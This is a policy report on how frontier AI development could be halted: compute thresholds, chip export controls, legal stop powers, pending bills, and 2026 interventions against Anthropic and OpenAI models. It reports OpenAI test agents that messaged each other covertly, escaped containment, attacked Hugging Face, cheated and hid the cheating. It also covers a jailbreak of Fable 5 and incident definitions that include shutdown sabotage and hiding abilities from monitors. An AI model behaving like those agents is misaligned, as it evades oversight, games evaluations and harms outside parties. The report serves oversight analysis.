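A compute threshold is a legal or agreed amount of training compute above which duties or prohibitions apply. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, thresholds are appealing because a developer can estimate its compute use before training starts, outsiders can verify the amount afterwards, and small companies and universities fall well below the threshold. The article recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, as the EU's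 AI Act does. Barnett and Al Ramiah and colleagues want a stricter limit, a ceiling that no developer may cross. A ceiling has to be set accurately, because any training run below it can go ahead.

The effect of a threshold also depends on which compute it counts. Estimates usually include only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU counts all the compute used to improve a model before deployment, including post-training and the production of artificial training data. A ceiling on pre-training alone would not cover reinforcement learning, which is the gap Kaplan pointed out in Pachocki's proposal.

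Algorithmic progress erodes any fixed threshold. If a capability takes *C* operations today and methods improve by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it takes

*C* / *r*^*t*.

The requirement falls tenfold after ln 10 / ln *r* years. The table applies this formula to a capability that requires 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Time until it costs 10^25 | Time until it costs 10^24 |
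| --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 13 months |

If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s. A tenfold reduction in the computation needed would lower that to 3,200 chips, and a hundredfold reduction would lower it to 320, few enough to fit in an ordinary building.

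The range of three to sixty comes from Barnett, who took it from several earlier estimates. The low end is better supported. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, compares three estimates: a halving of the required compute every eight months (Epoch AI), a fourfold improvement each year (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei), and a threefold improvement each year (*The Price of Progress*, 2025). *The Price of Progress* studied the cost of running models and tried to separate the effect of better methods from the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, so it provides only indirect evidence about training.

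The high end comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher. For each level on an index of model ability, Scher measured how fast the least training compute used to reach it fell as new models came out. He then averaged these rates, weighting the levels by his own judgment, and got about sixtyfold a year, or a halving every two months. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said he preferred the median because outliers affect it less. He also pointed to several levels, unaffected by some of the disputed models, at which compute fell 16-fold to 26-fold a year.

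Scher's figure may overstate how fast a ceiling would lose effectiveness. It measures how quickly developers match an ability that someone else has already reached, and they can often learn from the stronger model's answers. If a ceiling had kept everyone below a dangerous ability, developers would have no stronger model to learn from.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, though changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The article adds that most of the gain may come from better training data instead of new algorithms. If so, a ban on algorithmic research would miss much of the progress, since companies could keep improving their data.

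There is also evidence that limiting compute would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes account for most of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes work at the University of Chicago which found that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and test. If that pattern holds, researchers confined to small clusters would improve algorithms more slowly than the historical averages suggest, though they could still use any method already published.

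Regulators could lower the compute threshold as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. But by then the more efficient model already exists, so the panel would have to set the limit lower than current methods require. If it met once a year and wanted to keep a capability that now takes 10^26 operations to train out of reach until the next review, it would have to set the limit at about 3 × 10^25 if efficiency improves threefold in a year, and below 2 × 10^24 if it improves sixtyfold. The stricter limit would prohibit training runs of a size that many companies have already completed.

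Each reduction also brings smaller clusters under supervision, and developers could spread a training run over several sites to stay below the limit. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### When running a model longer makes it more capable

Training thresholds miss ability that a model gains after training. A "reasoning" model often solves harder problems when it uses more compute on each answer, and a company can also run many copies on the same problem. A model trained below the threshold could reach a dangerous ability with enough inference, the compute used to run it. Barnett proposes monitoring inference as well, though he notes that this may be necessary only on large clusters if the dangerous uses take a lot of compute.

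That protection could fade quickly. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling fivefold to tenfold a year. If a dangerous task required $1 million of inference today and its price fell at the same rate, in three to just over four years it would cost $1,000, which many people could afford.

Limits on the number of chips work better here than limits on training, because companies use the same chips to train models and to run them. A limit on chips forces a company to choose between training its next model, running its current one for longer, and serving its customers.

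### What have chip restrictions done so far?

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, but it relaxed its policy on some of them in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials began to consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default.

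Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computing power in other countries. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that earlier Commerce Department guidance addressed a related gap by saying licenses would be required for sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad. The guidance did not tell data centers to stop using the chips they already had.

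In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule aimed at companies that rent access to chips instead of buying them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units on a US scale of processing performance, and it applies across linked sites as well as to single ones. The rule also restricts chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of concern that buyers there would pass the chips on.

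*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts that limit at about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. On the assumptions used above, 750 H100s could perform roughly 10^25 training operations in a year. The rule therefore allows substantial training runs, and more if a company can rent from several unconnected operators.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, responded within days by abandoning a plan to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power. Cornelißen calculates that its next model,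 Kimi K4, would in that case arrive in mid-2027.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a limit on compute can slow a frontier developer, but it is a forecast that insiders made a week after the rule took effect, and it assumes a complete loss of access. The effect of chips is also hard to isolate. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026, and the new rule could push the launch into 2027. But one of the sources said that part of the delay came from American companies' defenses against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

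Distillation can partly replace compute. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best US systems despite the company's limited hardware. But K3 is poor evidence that a developer can do without advanced chips. Moonshot faces allegations that it copied abilities from US models and used restricted Nvidia hardware, and Cornelißen cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3.

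A shortage of computing power may affect customers before it affects researchers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing power (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In November, DeepSeek limited non-paying users and cut off long conversations (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). A company could ration its public service in the same way to protect an important training run, so a moderate shortage might reduce its revenue without delaying the run.

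Export controls also work too slowly for an emergency. The United States took four years to move from its first chip restrictions to a rule on remote access. The rule gives data centers that already provide Chinese companies with significant compute 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or risk being refused future chips. If a developer began a training run as long as GPT-4's when the rule took effect, it could nearly finish before the deadline.

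## Who has the legal power to order a halt?

Chip controls can slow a project, but officials need legal power over AI development itself to stop a developer that already has its chips. Few such powers exist, and most apply only after a model is released to the public. The European Commission can order a company to take a model off the market, and Chinese regulators can suspend a public AI service. The US government stopped or delayed models from two companies in 2026 without a law written for that purpose. The EU, China and the US all lack an AI law that clearly lets officials end a training run.

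Far more laws require companies to report dangers than allow anyone to order a halt. Reports help officials notice a danger sooner, and a clear power to act lets them decide faster because they don't have to spend days finding out whether an order would be lawful.

### Seven binding laws out of forty

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 laws, international declarations, technical standards and company policies on AI. It checked whether each one gave a public authority the power to order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required developers to build in a means of stopping the system. Only seven contained a binding rule of any of these kinds: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. The other 33 either don't mention halting or mention it without legal force.

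Even these seven provisions leave most of a project's life uncovered. Three of them (the EU's, Vietnam's and one of Korea's) provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. The other four apply to a service or someone's use of it. According to Perez, none of the seven gives anyone binding power over the decision to train a model.

Perez also found no instrument that fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, and when operation may resume. Coordination matters because several companies may control parts of one system, and an order to one company can leave the other parts running. Rules for restarting also affect the decision to stop, because an official who can't say how a company would get its product back has more reason to hesitate.

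The survey probably misses some laws, as Perez acknowledges, and it deliberately leaves out general ones that a government could use against an AI company, such as export controls. It also counts some laws generously. It includes California's AI Transparency Act because a provider must revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. Other customers can keep using the system. This is the American law that comes closest to a binding stop, but it concerns labeling and would not stop a model that could help design a virus.

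| Law | Stage it covers | Who can act | On what evidence | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Before release, if the developer volunteers | No one can order a halt | Classified tests of hacking ability | Up to 30 days of government access |
| California SB 53 | Incidents before or after release | The company reports; no one can order a halt | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
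| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incidents before or after release | The company reports; no one can order a halt | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Availability on the market | European Commission | The Commission's own assessment | No set period |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Sale and use | The business using the system; national authorities | A risk to health, safety or rights, or a breach of the rules | Up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules |
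| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Public services | The provider; regulators | Illegal content; refusal to correct it | Promptly for the provider, usually after warnings for regulators |
| Korea's informatization act | Use | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | No set period |
| Vietnam's AI law | Use | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | No set period |

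### The executive order and the unpublished framework

President Trump almost didn't sign the American order. In May 2026 the White House called off a signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review of new models could turn into a licensing requirement. The leaked draft would have given the government 90 days to review models before their release.

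On June 2, Trump signed a version with a shorter window. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still under development, so a cooperative company could involve officials quite early. But under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes the government to require a license to develop or release a model.

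The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out three gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The definition is a serious problem in the invented case of the dangerous virus because the NSA's test measures hacking. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking might never qualify for review.

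In practice the government soon had more control than the order gave it. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both for all users. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, officials had also begun to choose which companies could use the newest models early. A White House official told CNBC, however, that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

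The White House finalized its voluntary framework in August. It still had not published the text on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026) noted in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or who has seen it.

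Conner had argued for the term "de facto licensing" in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In Conner's account, the administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, and a company that saw what happened to Anthropic is unlikely to refuse. If that is right, the United States does have a working checkpoint at release, but it depends on companies' fear of what officials might do, since no statute specifies when officials may act or must stop.

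Because this arrangement has no set procedure, it can move quickly but is also easy to abuse. Conner, who works for a left-leaning think tank, describes a hypothetical White House that gives one political party's committee early access to a model before an election, or holds up a release while approving a rival's product in which the president's family has invested. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But nobody outside the government can easily check, and Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

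Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected in June that the executive order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Seventeen days before the action against Anthropic, Frazier and Rozenshtein had defended the canceled draft on related grounds. They argued that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise one in an emergency and probably overreach.

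The framework's legal weakness matters as much as the risk of abuse for anyone who wants to halt dangerous projects. A company with enough at stake could challenge it in court, and a future president could drop it without asking Congress. Its known uses concern access and release, and nothing public suggests that officials have used it to stop a company from training a model or using one internally.

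### State laws that require reports

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This could happen while only employees are using the model, so developers may have to report an incident before release.

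A frightening test result would usually not be enough to trigger a duty to report. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by a privacy think tank, explains that the state definitions otherwise require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a loss of property. In the virus case, the test on March 1 showed only that the model could help someone cause terrible harm. Nobody had yet been hurt, so neither law's incident rules would clearly require the company to tell anyone.

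Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services or to an office within New York's Department of Financial Services. Perez finds that neither statute tells the recipient what to do next or ensures that it has the expertise and authority to intervene. An official who reads a report could call the company, the police or the federal government, but can't order the company to shut the model down.

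Illinois's SB 315, which is not among Perez's forty instruments, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The requirement starts in 2028. Audits could reveal weak safeguards that a company would not report on its own. But a company that released main models as often as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 would release six or seven between audits.

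California may go further. In December 2026, its lawmakers introduced bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years, which could include these bills if they pass. Congress could therefore remove a state's checkpoint without creating an equivalent one.

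### What the European Commission can order

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 is the only binding stop provision in Perez's survey that applies to a general-purpose model rather than to a product built on one.

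The power covers only the European market, so a company could obey such an order in full while still selling the model in other countries, using it in its own laboratory and training the next one. That would be a reasonable outcome if the danger came from European customers misusing the model, but it would help much less if the model's work on its successor were the danger.

European rules also include a voluntary code of practice for these models. Companies that sign it promise to withhold or withdraw a model if they judge its risks to society as a whole unacceptable. Each company makes that judgment itself, so the promise adds little when a company and its critics disagree about the danger.

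The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. The developer must build in a stop button or something similar. A business that uses the system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed. Perez points out that the developer writes those instructions, and that the business has no independent way to find the risks they don't cover. National authorities can order a company to withdraw a system, but no public authority has the power to press the stop button itself.

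Companies must also report serious incidents involving these systems within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died and two in a few urgent categories. These deadlines resemble California's. They suit officials investigating a pattern of faulty products better than officials trying to stop an agent that is breaking into computers.

### China, Korea and Vietnam

China's 2023 measures on generative AI deal mainly with information. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service, but unless the circumstances are serious, they normally do so only after warnings, public criticism and an order to correct the fault.

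A newer set of measures, on AI that imitates human companions, took effect in July 2026 and comes closer to a safety rule. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Few other instruments deal with what a company must preserve. The measures do not cover a laboratory training a model that the public can't yet use.

These texts may understate what the Chinese government could do. Perez counted only laws about AI. By that method, the United States also has almost no power to stop a model, yet it stopped two in June. Chinese officials may have general powers over companies that matter more than anything in the AI measures.

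Korea has the broadest emergency power on paper. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the law spreads the power across the government and creates no institution to use it. Vietnam's law assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order them to suspend it. Both countries' powers apply to systems already in use, and neither country can use them to end the world's largest training runs if those take place elsewhere.

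### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, four American bills and two plans by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would each have added or strengthened a checkpoint.

| Proposal | Checkpoint it would add | How it would work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Use after release | The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act (July, since revised) | Development and release | The July version would let a cabinet secretary suspend either one |
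| Amodei's June plan | Release, and use after release | Government could block or reverse a release after outside tests |
| Amodei's November plan | Training and internal use | Government could block risky training, and a much stronger model would wait before helping to build the next |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Release | A new regulator would have to approve each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Training, internal use and release | Government evaluators would work inside companies, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow |

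An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, the finished model and every version of it under their control, and to state in advance when they would do so. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

**Shutdown after an incident.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, but the company would have to obey in the meantime.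 It could also go to a federal appeals court.

The bill rightly places review after the stop, an approach other proposals might copy. A hearing beforehand would delay the response by days, while a hearing afterwards still limits the damage from a mistaken order. The bill does less to limit how long a mistaken order can last. Perez notes that it sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting.

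Its deadlines for companies are looser. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, so officials might not know for two weeks that they had a decision to make, unless they learned of the incident some other way. The fine for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day. At that maximum, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from AI systems for the smallest company covered, but only 1% of it for a company with a hundred times that revenue.

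Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when. The Kill Switch Act does name the person who would use it, but its definition of an incident is harder to defend. The definition covers sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities from a monitor, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It also covers a system pursuing any goal its developer did not intend, which could describe a catastrophe or a fairly ordinary malfunction.

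The definition is also too narrow because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that the exception covers even this, though others could reply that the test ended when the agents got out. The exception clearly covers the virus case, where the warning is a test result, so the Secretary would have to wait until the model had done something outside the laboratory.

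A license requirement keeps a model off the market until someone approves it, so it can stop a release before any incident occurs. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. Like the FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts, it would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

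A regulator of this kind can review models only as fast as its staff allows. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a compulsory review before release would have real force only if the government's testing center, CAISI, could keep pace with every new frontier model. At the 2026 release pace, the GPT, Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Gemini Flash series together produce about 24 models a year. If each review took 30 days, the center would have an average of two of these models under review at a time. If each took 90 days, it would have six, without counting any other company's models.

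A release license would also come late. OpenAI may have used GPT-6.2 Astra, or a closely related model, for research at least ten weeks before customers got it, and thieves could copy a model's weights in that time. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group ARI and many other organizations asked for independent examination of models before companies use them internally and before they release them (ARI, 2026).

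According to FAI, a technology think tank, the first version of the FRONTIER Act included a power to suspend either a model's development or its deployment. That version would also have replaced new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place but, according to Hashim and colleagues, sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could then block a model as dangerous without a fixed standard for what counts as dangerous, and a company could exploit that in court.

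The SAFE AI Act would come closest to covering the earlier stages of development. Its evaluators would work inside AI companies, where they could see test results as soon as the staff did. Its limits on how fast capabilities grow could apply to a model that no customer had used. But most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months, and at the current pace a company could release nine or ten models in that time.

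### Amodei's plans and the charge of capture

Amodei's proposals moved to earlier stages of AI development during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI models to airplanes and proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would check each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted the law to limit this power to those four dangers and to guard against political favoritism.

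Amodei also wrote that the most powerful systems might one day resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, and would then need tougher rules. By November he was asking for some of those rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Amodei still opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

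No other proposal aims so directly at the moment when one model starts to speed up the next. In the virus case, people needed 41 days to respond to the first warning. If testing began on the first day of the wait and found the danger at once, they would have 19 days to spare with a 60-day wait and 49 with a 90-day wait. If testing found the danger in the fourth week, the 60-day wait would leave too little time.

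The rule would also need a workable definition of "much stronger". A company that released six small improvements in a year might never trigger the wait, even if they added up to a huge advance. To catch this, the regulator would have to compare each new model with the last one that had been through a wait, not just with its immediate predecessor.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping the rules, or the regulator, to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would be among the few companies that could easily afford the tests, and its chief executive is helping to decide what they should measure. The June plan would also let private organizations do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers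 could be faster and more independent.

The charge is weaker as an argument for leaving things as they are, because large companies have an advantage under the unpublished framework too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left developers of open models out of its preview of the rules. A public statute would at least let smaller companies read the standard and challenge it. A wait before using a stronger model for research would burden the leading laboratories most, because they have the strongest models.

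None of these proposals is law. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on its first day and the president signed it at once, most of its measures would not start until July 2028.

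## How quickly have AI systems been stopped so far?

In the summer of 2026, before any of those bills became law, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third. Weeks later, OpenAI shut down a research model of its own after agents running on it broke into another company's servers. Once someone decided to stop a system, stopping it took hours or days, but noticing the problem could take far longer. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble in May and did not understand them until July 20.

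### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations to use in defending software. It released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, but by Friday night no customer could use either model.

| Phase | When (US Eastern time) | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | June 9 to 11 | Amazon researchers found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic and the government |
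| Deciding | June 11 to 5:21 p.m. on June 12 | Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, then gave it a deadline by phone, then sent a formal order |
| Acting | 5:21 p.m. to about 10 p.m. on June 12 | Anthropic disabled both models for every user |
| Restarting | June 14 to July 1 | Anthropic negotiated, added a safeguard and restored access in stages |

Officials heard about the problem partly by luck. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was already due to speak to the White House about something else. When he mentioned what his researchers had found, officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the administration that evening and the next morning, so the news might have got through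 without him.

Many accounts say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. A source at the company told Axios that this deadline was set in a phone call at 1 p.m. on Friday. It passed with the models still running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives 5:21 p.m. as the time the formal order arrived, and the models went offline about four and a half hours later. The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had resisted hours of requests but obeyed the order at once, though a lawyer told Herrera and Nolan that its legal basis was very shaky.

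The government was also considering a halt well before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Amazon's report may have prompted a decision the government was already close to making, in which case a government with no prior concerns would need more than a day to act. On the other hand, Anthropic had told officials several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company told Axios that the officials did not object, so they could have intervened before the public had the model.

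This jailbreak probably did not justify a halt. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's method led the model to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. A person familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic is not neutral, but it named the models it had tested, while the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The case shows that officials can act quickly on a warning, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can tell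 a serious warning from a minor one.

The stop was fast because Anthropic had not published the weights. Customers reached the models over the internet, so one company could cut off hundreds of millions of people in an evening.

The cutoff was also broader than the government had ordered. The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. If a regulator wants a narrow stop, the company may need to have built a way to carry it out beforehand.

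Restarting took 19 days. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday, June 14, but these had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

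None of this stopped Anthropic from training models. The directive covered access to two models, and the company's other models stayed on sale. Its foreign employees temporarily lost a research tool, which may have slowed some work, but Claude Opus 5 still came out on July 24, the usual eight weeks after its predecessor.

### GPT-5.6

The second intervention began before the model was on sale. The Information reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on June 24 that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this. Two White House offices made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

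It is less clear what officials had noticed, because Axios' source mentioned only "security concerns". The government had just ordered Mythos 5 off the market, and OpenAI's next model was likely to be good at hacking as well. Officials may therefore have acted on what Mythos 5, a rival's model, could do. If so, this is the only one of the three cases in which people used a warning from one project to delay another.

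The decision took about two weeks. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that from June 26, customers needed clearance from the US government to get the preview of GPT 5.6. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the government gave the go-ahead on July 7, though the White House again denied that companies need its permission. OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9.

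Acting on the request took almost no time, because OpenAI only had to keep most customers waiting. The public waited at least 13 days from the start of the preview. The full delay could be longer, depending on when OpenAI had originally planned to launch. Selected partners had the model throughout, and OpenAI kept using it internally.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It ran many copies as agents and meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. More than 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and over 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to do well on the test, partly by cheating and hiding the cheating. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report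 on the incident.

| Date | Phase | Who noticed or did what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around May 26 | Noticing | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Deciding | On-call staff traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that OpenAI did not need to stop it |
| July 5 | Acting, in part | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal service and switched it off; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
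| July 13 | Acting | Hugging Face cut off the intruders without knowing who they were |
| July 16 | Noticing | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| July 17 | Noticing | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data |
| July 19 | Noticing | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| July 20 | Deciding and acting | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and stopped the test |
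| July 25 | Acting | OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | Acting | OpenAI found another saved copy from the same family and shut it down |

OpenAI thus traced the attack to its own agents a week after Hugging Face had ended it and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the intruders' first action to July 9 and their last to July 13, about four and a half days later, so Hugging Face took at most that long to notice and respond. It could defend its servers without knowing where the attack came from, but only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves.

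OpenAI may also have unintentionally helped Hugging Face stop the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated part of the incident at OpenAI's request and found that many of the attacking agents were gone before the incident ended. According to *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026), the investigators thought OpenAI had probably ended those agents' test runs without realizing what the agents were doing. If so, Hugging Face's defense looks less reassuring. The investigators couldn't confirm this because they had six days on site and no access to the model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI had failed to keep about 10% of the agents' logs.

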